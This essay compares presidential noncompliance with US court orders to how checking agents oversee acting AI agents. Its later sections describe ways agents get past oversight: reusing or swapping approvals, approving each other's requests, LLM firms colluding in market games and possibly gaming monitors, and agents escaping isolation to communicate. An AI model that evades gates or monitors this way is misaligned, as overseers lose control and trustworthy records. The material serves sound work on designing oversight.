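Shame doesn't always work. The Energy Department withheld documents in a lawsuit over a nuclear plant, and nine months after a judge found it in contempt, it still hadn't fully complied. The evidence is also biased, since officials have good reason to tell an interviewer that they obey the law. Still, judges have recorded many cases in which an agency began to act after only a threat of contempt.

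Parrillo warned that this pressure depends on two conditions. Disobedience has to be rare, because a finding doesn't single anyone out once disobedience is common. Officials also have to care what people who value obedience to courts think of them, and he worried that party members might one day refuse to see any shame in a finding against their own side.

### Violations in 2025 and 2026

Disobedience became much more common after Trump returned to office. The Associated Press's review of the administration's first 15 months, published in May 2026, appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*. District judges had found violations in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration's actions. That implies courts had blocked actions in roughly 250 of the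 more than 700 lawsuits filed. Judges had also recently identified more than 250 instances of noncompliance in individual immigration cases, such as keeping people locked up past a court-ordered release date.

Reporters began with cases that watchdog groups had compiled, searched the news for more, and checked the findings against court records, according to WTOP, a Washington radio station that carried the agency's summary. They counted a lawsuit only if a judge had clearly found a violation in writing, so they left out four in which judges had merely criticised the government's response. This method probably misses some obscure cases, and it can't include disobedience that a judge has not yet ruled on.

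The total isn't comparable with Parrillo's 82, because the reporters counted any finding of a violation, whether or not the judge held anyone in contempt. There is also no matching count for earlier presidents. Legal scholars and former judges told the reporters that they could remember at most a few violations in a four-year term. Their recollections are less reliable than a search of court records, but faulty memory is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

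Little of this was open defiance, because government lawyers usually denied that they were disobeying. After Judge William Smith stopped the Department of Homeland Security from tying disaster relief to cooperation on immigration, the department kept the condition on some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned him. Smith called this "ham-handed". Judge Jamal Whitehead accused the Justice Department of "hallucinating new text" in an appeals court's ruling on refugees. When Judge Sunshine Sykes ruled against holding immigrants without bond, a senior official said her decision wasn't binding, and the detentions continued.

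The White House replied that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that it would keep complying with lawful ones. Will Chamberlain, of the conservative Article III Project, said officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court had allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's efforts to correct or punish the disobedience, or both. In one of those 15, Sykes's case, an appeals court ruled that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring bond hearings nationwide.

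These reversals show that some of the orders went too far, but they don't excuse the earlier disobedience, because an order normally binds people until a court suspends or overturns it. In 1967 the Supreme Court applied this rule to Martin Luther King and other civil rights marchers, upholding their jail terms for defying an injunction without letting them argue that it was unconstitutional. An administration that ignores an order and then wins on appeal has been allowed to challenge the order after disobeying it, which King was not allowed to do.

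Justice Sonia Sotomayor similarly wrote in a 2025 dissent that each time the Supreme Court "rewards noncompliance with discretionary relief," it damages respect for courts. If officials can disobey a district judge for a few months and then have a fair chance of winning on appeal, they have little reason to comply in the meantime. Even so, officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits.

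Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents had appointed seven. The difference could reflect partisan judging, but people who sue the government also often choose a court where they expect a sympathetic judge. To separate these explanations, we would need to know who appointed the judges in all 250 or so lawsuits. But the seven Republican appointees make it hard to attribute the whole record to hostile Democrats.

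### The deportation flights

The best-known contempt case began on 15 March 2025. Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century wartime law, to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to a gang. At a hurried hearing, James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, told the government to turn round two planes carrying some of them to El Salvador. The planes flew on, and the men spent months in a Salvadoran prison.

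In April 2025 the Supreme Court threw out Boasberg's order because the men should have brought their cases where the government was holding them. Boasberg still pursued contempt, since the order had been in force when the planes landed, and found probable cause that the government had committed criminal contempt. He then tried to find out who was responsible.

He has spent most of the time since then waiting for appeals court judges to rule. One panel put the inquiry on hold. The full court let him restart it in November 2025, and he ordered testimony from a senior Justice Department lawyer and from a former colleague turned whistleblower (Cole, 2026, *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials*). In April 2026, before he could hear them in full proceedings, another panel ordered him to stop by a vote of two to one, with two Trump appointees in the majority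 and a Biden appointee dissenting.

The majority argued mainly that criminal contempt requires a "clear and specific" order, as the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court orders judge to end contempt investigation of Trump administration deportation flights* (2026) reported. Boasberg had said aloud that the planes must turn round, but he had not clearly barred officials from handing the men to El Salvador. The requirement is reasonable, because nobody should go to jail for breaking a rule they couldn't identify, but officials can hardly have thought that the handover was compatible with what he had told them in court, since men on a plane that has turned round can't end up in a Salvadoran prison.

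The majority also objected to a judge investigating the executive's decisions on national security. Judge Michelle Childs dissented, arguing that courts punish contempt to "preserve and enforce our law", not out of vanity (CBS News, *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights of Venezuelan migrants*). In *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, the legal scholar Lederman (2026) accused the panel of effectively condoning a plot by senior officials to disable judicial review.

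The full appeals court heard the case again on 29 September 2026, a year and a half into the dispute, to consider whether Boasberg could ask who had given the order. The government had by then named Kristi Noem, the former secretary of homeland security, as the official who decided to let the deportations continue. Its lawyer argued that Boasberg should refer her for contempt without investigating further, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. The referral would go to the Justice Department, which could then decline to prosecute. The Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights* (2026) reported that several judges sounded sceptical of the government's case but didn't indicate when they would rule.

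### Who may prosecute the prosecutors

Judge April Perry in Chicago got further with a different inquiry. In May 2026, as she pressed prosecutors for full transcripts of the grand jury proceedings, the Justice Department dropped its case against the "Broadview Six", who had protested against immigration enforcement. The transcripts showed misconduct in front of the grand jury, and Perry is examining whether prosecutors misled her about it. Her inquiry concerns honesty to the court rather than a defied order, but it tests the same powers.

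The department tried to stop Perry by asking her to delay the hearing or drop the investigation, according to the Associated Press' *A failed case against ICE protesters puts Trump's top Chicago prosecutor under scrutiny*. It also claimed that legal privilege protected some of the testimony. Perry called its privilege claims "frivolous" and threatened penalties for making them in bad faith, according to Seidel's *Judge's Warning Ahead of High-Stakes Hearing*. She also pointed out that contempt charges have a one-year deadline and that some of the conduct dated from March 2026. With such a deadline, a long enough appeal could end a case before anyone decides it.

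On 2 December Perry questioned Andrew Boutros, the chief federal prosecutor in Chicago, for more than two hours. He had told her that he didn't know about the misconduct until April 2026. But computer records showed that in October 2025 he had opened a transcript documenting it. He said he didn't remember reading it (Seidel, Sherry and Cardona-Maguigad, *Chicago's Top Fed Takes the Stand in Tainted Case*). Perry made no ruling that day. Even if she never punishes anyone, the hearing brought out facts that the government had not volunteered, without any action by marshals.

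If she finds criminal contempt, the next dispute will be over who prosecutes it. The department says only it can. Perry asked for advice from William Baude, a conservative law professor who once clerked for Chief Justice John Roberts. He concluded that judges may appoint and supervise an outside prosecutor, and that they have a special need to do so "when the executive branch defies or deceives the courts". Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Showdown This Week Over Ever Holding the Trump DOJ to Account*, which strongly opposes the administration, points out an inconsistency in the department's arguments. The department told Boasberg that he already knew enough to refer the case and so couldn't investigate further, but told Perry that she knew too little to investigate further.

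Baude's view seems right as a way for courts to protect themselves, because a department that controls every prosecution of its own lawyers has an obvious conflict of interest. Even so, the president could still pardon anyone convicted.

### What the government gains from delay

Other judges have found officials in contempt more quickly. *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case* (Boyle, 2026) reports that a Pennsylvania judge held three senior officials in civil contempt in October 2026. Immigration authorities had rearrested a man whom a court had released, then repeatedly failed to answer the judge's questions about it. An order about one detainee is easier to enforce than one about a national policy, because the judge can check whether he is free.

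Many judges still hesitate to hold officials in contempt. A 2025 law requires the Justice Department to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. In June 2026 Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered it to start reviewing foreign-language documents by 2 July. The department missed the deadline, and the journalist who had sued asked Sullivan to hold Attorney General Todd Blanche in contempt. In September Sullivan called contempt premature and set a new date, then paused it so that the government could appeal. On 28 October the appeals court refused to suspend the order, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Trump DOJ's Bid to Halt Epstein Files Review* (2026). By then the government had delayed the start of the review by almost four months, despite losing in both courts.

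Delay matters less if officials obey an order while they appeal it. When the administration tried to fire the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, in August 2025, a court blocked the removal. The appeals court upheld that decision only in November 2026, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*, but the block had protected his job in the meantime. Delay does the most damage when people have to act before the dispute ends. A judge told the Education Department not to cancel certain grants, and the department then put new limits on them. Before the judge had decided whether the limits broke her order, some school districts laid off mental health workers because they couldn't count on a full year of money.

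Even before any penalty is imposed, judges can respond by trusting the government less. They normally apply a "presumption of regularity", which means they assume officials have acted properly unless someone shows otherwise. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the kinds of conduct since January 2025 that have led courts to stop presuming this of the administration. A judge who no longer takes a government lawyer's word can demand sworn evidence and write more detailed orders. This makes later cases harder for the government, and judges can do it without the executive's cooperation. But it doesn't help someone who has already been deported, and a higher court may remain more trusting.

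### The Supreme Court and the tariffs

Trump treated the Supreme Court more carefully than the district courts. In February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let him impose tariffs, a central part of his economic policy. Two of his appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, joined the majority. He attacked the justices in public, but his administration stopped collecting those tariffs within days.

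On the day of the ruling, he also announced a new tariff on most imports under a 1974 trade law, which allows rates of up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends them. Congress's second child labour law had similarly relied on a different power from the first. The new tariff wasn't disobedience, because the Court had ruled only on the 1977 law, and whether the 1974 law fitted the circumstances was a separate question. Importers still had to pay, but Trump could no longer set any rate for any country for as long as he liked. The justices left lower courts to work out how importers would get back what they had already paid.

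The ruling is good evidence that the Court can still constrain a president on something he cares about, but complying was fairly easy because he had another law to use. An earlier case was less reassuring. In April 2025 the Court told the administration to "facilitate" the release of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. Government lawyers argued for weeks that this required little more than removing obstacles on the American side. Abrego Garcia returned in June to face criminal charges. The Court has had few direct tests of this kind, partly because it has often sided with the administration before one could arise.

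### Brazil's police and a former president

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court got far more help from the police when it confronted Jair Bolsonaro, the country's president from 2019 to 2022. In August 2025 Justice Alexandre de Moraes put him under house arrest for breaking restrictions on his use of social media. In September a panel of the court convicted him of plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election, and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. Federal police took him into custody in November, after he damaged his ankle monitor with a soldering iron. Days later he began serving his sentence in a police building. Millions of Brazilians still supported him, and the Trump administration had imposed tariffs on Brazil and sanctions on Moraes, partly in protest at the prosecution.

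The Brazilian court has powers that Boasberg lacks. In 2019 it opened its own criminal inquiry into threats and false stories about its members and put Moraes in charge, with federal police to help him. Critics objected that this made the court victim, investigator and judge in the same case. The US Justice Department makes a milder version of this complaint about Boasberg.

The police also no longer worked for Bolsonaro. They answered to the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had beaten him in the election, and it had no reason to protect him. His case shows that a high court can jail a popular politician once he has lost control of the executive. It is weaker evidence about what a court can do to a sitting president, which is the situation American judges face.

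The same court had more trouble with a politician who still held power. In December 2016 one of its justices ordered Renan Calheiros, the president of the Senate, to step down because he was facing a criminal trial. Calheiros stayed in office, and the Senate's leadership backed him. Two days later the full court let him keep the post and only removed him from the line of succession to the presidency.

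## What purse and sword correspond to in a group of AI agents

Whether a court could make a politician obey has often depended on who controlled the police, the prosecutors and the money. A similar question arises when one AI agent judges another. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by issuing commands, such as to edit a file or send a payment. The acting agent does the task, and the checking agent judges what it does.

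In a group of AI agents, the sword is control over whether an action executes. Whoever holds it can grant permissions, issue the credentials an agent needs to enter other systems, and shut an agent down. The purse is control over computing power, budgets, and which agent gets which task.

A government has its own soldiers and officials, and Georgia controlled the prison that held Samuel Worcester. An acting agent usually has nothing similar. A language model only produces text, and other software, called the runtime, carries out the commands in that text. The agent controls only what the system's operator has given it access to. The operator typically holds both the sword and the purse, and also chooses the agent that acts as judge.

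### Four kinds of checking agent

Suppose an acting agent wants to delete an old customer database to free up storage, and a checking agent thinks the backup is incomplete. What happens next depends on the checking agent's powers.

| Checking agent | What it can do | What its objection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Tell the acting agent about the backup | The acting agent changing its mind |
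| Reporter | Tell a human or other agents | Someone with power over the acting agent reading the report, agreeing and stepping in |
| Gatekeeper | Withhold an approval that the deletion needs | The runtime refusing to delete without approval |
| Enforcer | Cut off the acting agent's access or budget, or shut it down | The runtime obeying the checking agent's orders |

The adviser is weaker than any of the courts discussed so far, because courts publish their rulings and only the acting agent hears the adviser. The reporter is closest to a court without purse or sword. An enforcer has the powers that Hamilton said the judiciary lacked.

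The gatekeeper controls a gate, a point where an action can't proceed without another party's approval. In this it is much like a criminal court, which Hall found powerful because prosecutors can't convict anyone without it. But a gate can only block actions, so the gatekeeper can stop the deletion but can't make the acting agent complete the backup or restore a database that is already gone.

These distinctions are older than language models. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) credits the standard vocabulary of regimentation, enforcement and sanction to earlier research on normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of agents governed by explicit rules. Regimentation, such as a gate, makes it impossible to break a rule. A sanction, such as a fine, penalizes an agent for breaking one.

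### Designs that give the judges a sword and a purse

The most elaborate of the recent designs imitates a constitution. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, describe an economy of agents that belong to many different owners, so no single operator can give them all orders. Agents write the rules, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A task goes through these steps:

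1. Agents propose a way to divide up the task and vote on it. Software rejects any plan that exceeds its budget or breaks other constitutional limits.
2. Agents bid for the work, and software picks the winner by reputation, skill and price.
3. The winner does the work and locks in a record of what it did before anyone evaluates it.
4. A module called the Guardian compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. If something looks abnormal, the Guardian freezes the work automatically and refers the case to humans.
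5. An Override Panel of at least five people can lift the freeze or order a sanction, such as confiscating part of the deposit that the agent's owner has put up.

The panel can also amend the constitution, which few courts can do. Ruan and Zhang write that its members "cannot command either branch", but the panel has little need to, because it can freeze any agent and take its owner's money.

Reputation gives this system a strong purse even when the panel does nothing. By default, the bidding formula gives 60% of the weight to quality (reputation multiplied by how well the agent's skills fit the task) and 40% to price. If two agents fit a task perfectly but have reputations of 0.9 and 0.5, the second has to undercut the first by more than 60% of the task's budget to win. An agent with a bad record would soon struggle to find work.

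There is little evidence for any of this yet. Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilots, with five agents and mock contracts, and they describe all their claims as hypotheses. In their planned experiment, a fixed set of decision rules stands in for the human panel, so even good results wouldn't show how well real people would judge.

The design grew out of a larger one by its first author. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes eight types of smart contract for the NetX blockchain. Some set out the mission and its limits, and agents do the work inside protected hardware. A separate branch acts as a gatekeeper, verifying the output before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. That branch sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised organisation that acts as the court. The system can punish an offender by taking its deposit and suspending its payments.

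Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical cross-border financial settlement, in a working paper that had not yet been peer-reviewed. He works for the foundation behind NetX, so he has an interest in the idea succeeding. He concedes that more theory is needed on when the DAO's decisions would "command the assent of all participants". Political scientists have the same difficulty explaining why people accept a court's rulings.

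*Agoran* (2025), a design for a marketplace in which agents negotiate over mobile network resources, has a simpler enforcer. Its judicial agent scores each message for signs of abuse, collusion or false content. It lets harmless messages through, warns the sender of a borderline one, and automatically fines the sender of a malicious one by temporarily reducing its influence. The same agent investigates, judges and punishes, so if it misreads a message, the fine takes effect before anyone else has looked at the case.

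### Designs that separate judging from enforcing

Other designs keep the judge away from the sword but make the people or systems that hold it obey automatically. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes this for companies whose agents work with sensitive records. One part of the system, the reasoning plane, does all the judging. It looks at the agent's plan, what the agent has already done in the session, and the chain of people and agents that gave it authority. It then sends instructions to four security systems that most companies already have:

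- The network system controls which services the agent can contact.
- The identity system issues short-lived credentials.
- The endpoint system checks the machine on which the action will run.
- The data system limits which records the agent can retrieve.

In Tallam's design, each system reports whether it carried out its instruction, and the reports go into a single record with the original decision. If a system that the action depends on doesn't respond, the action does not go ahead, which engineers call failing closed. Inaction had the opposite effect in *Worcester*, where the missionaries stayed in prison because Georgia did nothing.

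Besides approving or rejecting an action, the reasoning plane can also pause it, refer it to a human, change the details of the command, postpone it until some condition holds, undo it, or narrow the agent's permissions. Tallam identifies seven points at which it can step in, from when a plan is formed to when the record is sealed. The fifth is when a command leaves the system. After that, blocking the action is no longer enough, and someone has to repair its effects.

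Tallam had tested the core of the decision software but not yet the full system with a live agent. The core applied limits on delegated authority correctly in every trial and reached decisions within a few millionths of a second. The design assumes that nobody has compromised the reasoning plane.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) separates the jobs further. One layer proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies the authorisation before anything happens. This resembles the path from a judge's opinion to a written order to the marshal who carries it out. The arrangement protects the system only if the deciding layer receives trustworthy information. If an acting agent can falsify the facts of the case, the deciding layer may approve an action it would otherwise have refused, and every later step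 will carry out the wrong decision. The book is conceptual and reports no measurements.

The best-tested of these designs relies on separation of duties, the old accounting principle that the person who requests a payment should not also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) names its version after the Three Departments of imperial China, which drafted, reviewed and executed policy. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate rules on it, and an executor runs it only if the gate approves. An auditor later reviews the log and reports anything unresolved, but can't stop or punish anyone.

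Jing first tested three language models without a gate. He told them to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation and asked them to rule on a series of requests. They allowed 78% of the dangerous ones. He then tested the full design on 313 cases. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when commands ran directly and 7.7% of the time with all the protections in place.

About a quarter of that improvement came from the final addition, a sandbox that limits which parts of the computer a program can access. Without it, 30.8% of attacks succeeded. The protections also blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks.

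Two of the flaws Jing found resemble ways that governments evade rulings. In an early version, someone could get a file approved, then swap it for a different one and run that. In a later version, they could reuse an old approval. Jing fixed these flaws by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and making each approval valid only once.

Jing also cites a warning from an industry analysis. Separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can approve theirs "by routing through each other". Suppose agent A needs approval for a payment and agent B needs approval for a deletion. If they check each other, they can agree to approve everything, and both requests will go through. If both run on the same model, they may not need a deal, since each is likely to accept the other's reasoning. Jing did not test for collusion between agents,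 so his figures don't show how well the design would withstand it.

| Design | Who or what judges | Who or what enforces | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and Zhang | The Guardian, then a human panel | Smart contracts | Small pilots with mock contracts |
| Ruan | A verification branch, then the Judicial DAO | Smart contracts and protected hardware | Nothing beyond an example on paper |
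| Tallam | The reasoning plane | Four existing security systems | The core decision software |
| Goujon | A decision layer | A separate checkpoint | Nothing |
| Jing | A policy gate | An executor and a sandbox | 313 cases, but not collusion |

Jing's gate applies 17 fixed rules and isn't an AI agent, so its results are evidence that a rule-based gate can work. They are weaker evidence about a gate controlled by a language model, which could understand unusual cases better but could also be persuaded to make wrong decisions.

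### What a gate costs

Courts can obstruct good policies as well as bad ones, and so can gates. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical governments into ways of organising AI agents and tested each with three language models. Their version of the US federal government had nine stages, including five gates that could each end a task by rejecting it. On a set of 23 office tasks, it scored 43%, 13% and 51% with the three models, while the best design for each model scored 88%, 67% and 88%. With two of the three models, a single agent did better than the American design.

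Their version of China's Three Departments had a single gate, which sent rejected work back for revision. With one model, this design performed best of all. But with another, the gate rejected work up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps without getting approval.

These scores measure whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they did anything harmful, so a gate that correctly stopped a dangerous action would look like a failure. But the results show why an operator might be tempted to remove a gate, especially if its benefit is that accidents don't happen.

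How much authority a checking agent should have is a separate question from how good its judgment is. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this by giving the same reviews different levels of authority. In each task, one agent had to choose, from seven options, the one that did the most good while satisfying a fixed rule. A reviewer running on the same model then checked the choice. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the original choice. Under an "evidence gate", it did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke the rule and that its own did not. The gate is a bit like letting a court strike down a law for being unconstitutional but not for being unwise.

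On one set of tasks, two small open models each replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones when they had broad authority. The evidence gate prevented all these mistakes. But on another set of tasks, about choosing public projects, the gate also blocked many improvements. With one of the models, Mistral, the gate raised the share of best choices by 40.6 percentage points when the original choice was correct, and lowered it by 87.5 points when the original choice followed the rule but could have been better. Leaving aside choices that broke the rule, the gate therefore helped on average only if more than 87.5 / (87.5 + 40.6), or about 68%, of the original choices were correct.

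In a further test, Ali let the reviewers refer a case upwards if they couldn't verify it. Neither model did so in any of 288 reviews. A design that relies on a checking agent to call a human when it is unsure may therefore not work, at least with models this small.

### When an acting agent should yield

Vanberg's compliance condition can be applied to an acting agent whose checker can only report. Suppose the agent gains 10 from an action and loses 40 if the checking agent reports it and a human upholds the objection. The units could be payments, reputation or anything else the agent acts to increase. If *p* is the chance that this happens, the expected loss is 40*p*. Assuming the agent yields when the gain and the expected loss are equal, it yields only if

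**40*p* ≥ 10, or *p* ≥ 25%.**

The human has to read the report and also agree with it, so *p* is the product of two chances.

| Chance that a human reads the report | Chance that the human then upholds it | *p* | Expected loss | Acting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 18% | 7.2 | Goes ahead |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 12 | Yields |
| 95% | 20% | 19% | 7.6 | Goes ahead |

In the last row, the human reads almost every report but usually sides with the acting agent, so better reporting would make almost no difference. Similarly, most of the Bavarians who spoke up sided with their government over the crucifixes.

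Ruan and Zhang use nearly the same condition to set deposits. The chance of detection times the deposit times the share an offender forfeits must exceed the profit from cheating. With a deposit of 100, a forfeit of 40% and a profit of 10, the chance of detection must again exceed 25%.

If the review comes before the action and an upheld objection stops it, the agent also loses the gain of 10. Going ahead is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, and the threshold falls to 20%. But if the gate only blocks the action and nobody penalises the attempt, the agent loses nothing by trying repeatedly, with a slightly different request each time. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the gate, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. So a gatekeeper may still need a reporter to tell someone about repeated attempts.

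Deterrence also works only if the objections are reasonably accurate. If humans are as likely to uphold an objection to a harmless action as to a harmful one, the acting agent has no reason to treat the two actions differently. It may avoid both, giving up useful work, or carry on with both.

### Judges that the operator can replace

Dahl thought the US Supreme Court stayed close to lawmakers because they regularly appointed new justices. An operator has far more control over a checking agent, because it can choose the agent's model, write its instructions and replace it in an afternoon, without waiting for a vacancy or a Senate vote. Hamilton thought courts needed permanent tenure above all, and a checking agent has nothing like it. An operator who finds the agent's objections annoying could keep adjusting it until it objects less, and might sincerely see this as fixing a bug.

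Even an operator who wants a strict checker may end up with one that makes the same mistakes as the acting agent. If both come from the same developer or run on the same model, they have probably learned the same false beliefs and share the same blind spots. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an acting agent makes ten serious mistakes, an independent checker that misses 10% of them lets one through, while a checker that shares the model and misses 80% lets eight through. Ruan and Zhang similarly argue that if several agents check a result using one model, their errors may become almost perfectly correlated, so extra checkers add little. They recommend using models from different providers but have not measured how much this helps. Different companies' models may still learn some of the same errors from similar training data.

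When justices share the lawmakers' views, an outsider can read their opinions and disagree. An error that two agents share is harder to notice because neither agent detects it. The operator sees only their agreement, which looks like good work. A low number of objections is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a court's compliance rate. It could mean that the acting agent behaves well or that the checker can't detect what is wrong.

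### A small audience with better records

When a government ignores a court, voters may punish the government. A checking agent may have only one busy employee to appeal to, who is judged on whether the work gets done. That employee may have no more reason to uphold an objection than Germany's parties had to complain about their own subsidies. Other agents could in principle act as a public by refusing to work with an offender, but they would face Weingast's problem too, because each would need to expect the others to refuse.

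An acting agent also may not weigh gains and losses as the compliance condition assumes. A language model doesn't earn a salary or face re-election. A penalty changes what it does only if its training or instructions make it treat the penalty as a loss, and it may lack information about how likely a penalty is. In Ruan and Zhang's design, the agent's human owner loses the deposit, so the penalty works mainly by giving the owner a reason to fix or replace the agent.

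Agents may also care about something other than their own results. Ali cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate, and some risked failing their own tasks for a group project. Fining such an agent individually might not change its behaviour much.

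An operator, however, doesn't have to rely on deterrence, because it can retrain an agent, take away its permissions or switch it off. Judges can't do the same to a governor who keeps defying them. A reporter that convinces the operator may therefore achieve more than a court that convinces the voters.

Records could also be much better. Much of what officials do to evade a ruling happens in meetings and phone calls that nobody writes down, while a runtime can log every command an agent issues. This could bring the chance of noticing an evasion close to 100%, but only if the log is complete. When Jing had two processes write to his log at once, it silently lost about 10% of the records, and with eight it lost 31%. Somebody also has to read the log, and a thousand agents can produce more of it than any team of people could read. Another AI agent would probably have to do most of the reading,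 and it might share the blind spots of the agents it was checking.

The checker's biggest advantage over a court is timing. Judge Boasberg was still trying to find out who was responsible for the deportation flights more than a year after they had landed. A runtime can hold an action until the checker has ruled, and for many actions the delay would be too short for anyone to notice. But the operator has to decide in advance which actions must wait, and any action left off that list can go ahead without a ruling.

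## How AI agents respond to verdicts that nobody enforces

When a checking agent fails to prevent harm, it may have judged wrongly, the acting agent may have ignored it, or nobody with power over the acting agent may have heard the objection. These failures need different remedies. Suppose an acting agent attempts 100 harmful actions. The checking agent objects to 80 of them, the acting agent drops 40 of those, and a human hears about and stops another 20. Of the 40 that go ahead, the checking agent missed 20 and objected to the other 20. Penalties for ignoring objections could prevent only the 20 it objected to, while better judgment would help only with the 20 it missed, and the acting agent might ignore some of the new objections.

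### A ban with and without fines

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues compared a rule that was only stated with one backed by penalties. They used a Cournot game, in which two firms each decide how much of two products to make, and each product's price falls as the firms make more of it. If each firm leaves one product to the other, both can earn more at their customers' expense.

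Language models ran the firms and tried to maximise profit. In one condition, they faced no rule against collusion. In another, their instructions banned colluding or dividing the market. In the last, a program checked the market every round for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines, and occasionally a temporary suspension. The fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 100%. Both firms also received a notice each round about their status and the penalties they faced.

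The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, with 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
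| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban barely changed the average score, but its effect differed between models. Under the ban, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself and fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself. Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs, so some of the difference may be chance. Monitoring and fines lowered the score in all six pairings.

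Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this with almost the same inequality as Vanberg's compliance condition. But the threat of a penalty alone was rarely enough. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The experiment provides limited evidence about courts that can't enforce their verdicts. Under the written ban, nobody told a firm that it had broken the rule. The monitored firms received both a verdict and a fine, so we can't tell how much the verdict alone would have achieved. Testing this would require a condition with the same notices but no fines. The warnings are the closest to an unenforced verdict, since they cost a firm nothing, but firms knew that fines could follow. One firm could also receive many fines, so the totals don't show how many firms stopped after a warning.

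The program also looked for some of the same signs of collusion that the researchers used in their score, so a firm could have learned to look competitive without competing much harder. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds may encourage this. Total profits fell from about 79,800 with no rule to 66,800 with fines, which suggests that the firms' behaviour really changed, although the fines themselves may explain part of the drop.

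### Agents that can punish one another

The firms in the Cournot game faced a program that applied its penalties automatically. Without such a program, agents would have to punish each other, and each might prefer to leave the cost of punishing to somebody else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would punish each other in a public goods game. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put in a common pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each agent earns most by contributing nothing.

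Before contributing, each agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without these powers. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one. The game lasted 15 rounds. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
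|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |

Llama and GPT-4o nearly always chose the group with sanctions and then hardly punished anyone. They contributed a lot anyway, so actual punishment can't explain their cooperation, though the possibility of it might. If someone in their group had started cheating, the others could have punished them but might not have. If an operator relied on agents like these to enforce a checking agent's verdicts, violations could go unpunished.

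OpenAI's o1-mini, which is trained to reason at length before answering, mostly avoided the group with sanctions and contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning may make models less cooperative. But in their own results, o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

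At high effort, o3-mini also had the highest ratio of punishment to reward of any model tested, and it earned the least. Its agents averaged about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. This is probably because each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. So agents willing to punish can still leave the group worse off than if it had no rules.

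### Dissenters in a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A dissenter with the correct answer can get the others to agree only by persuading them.

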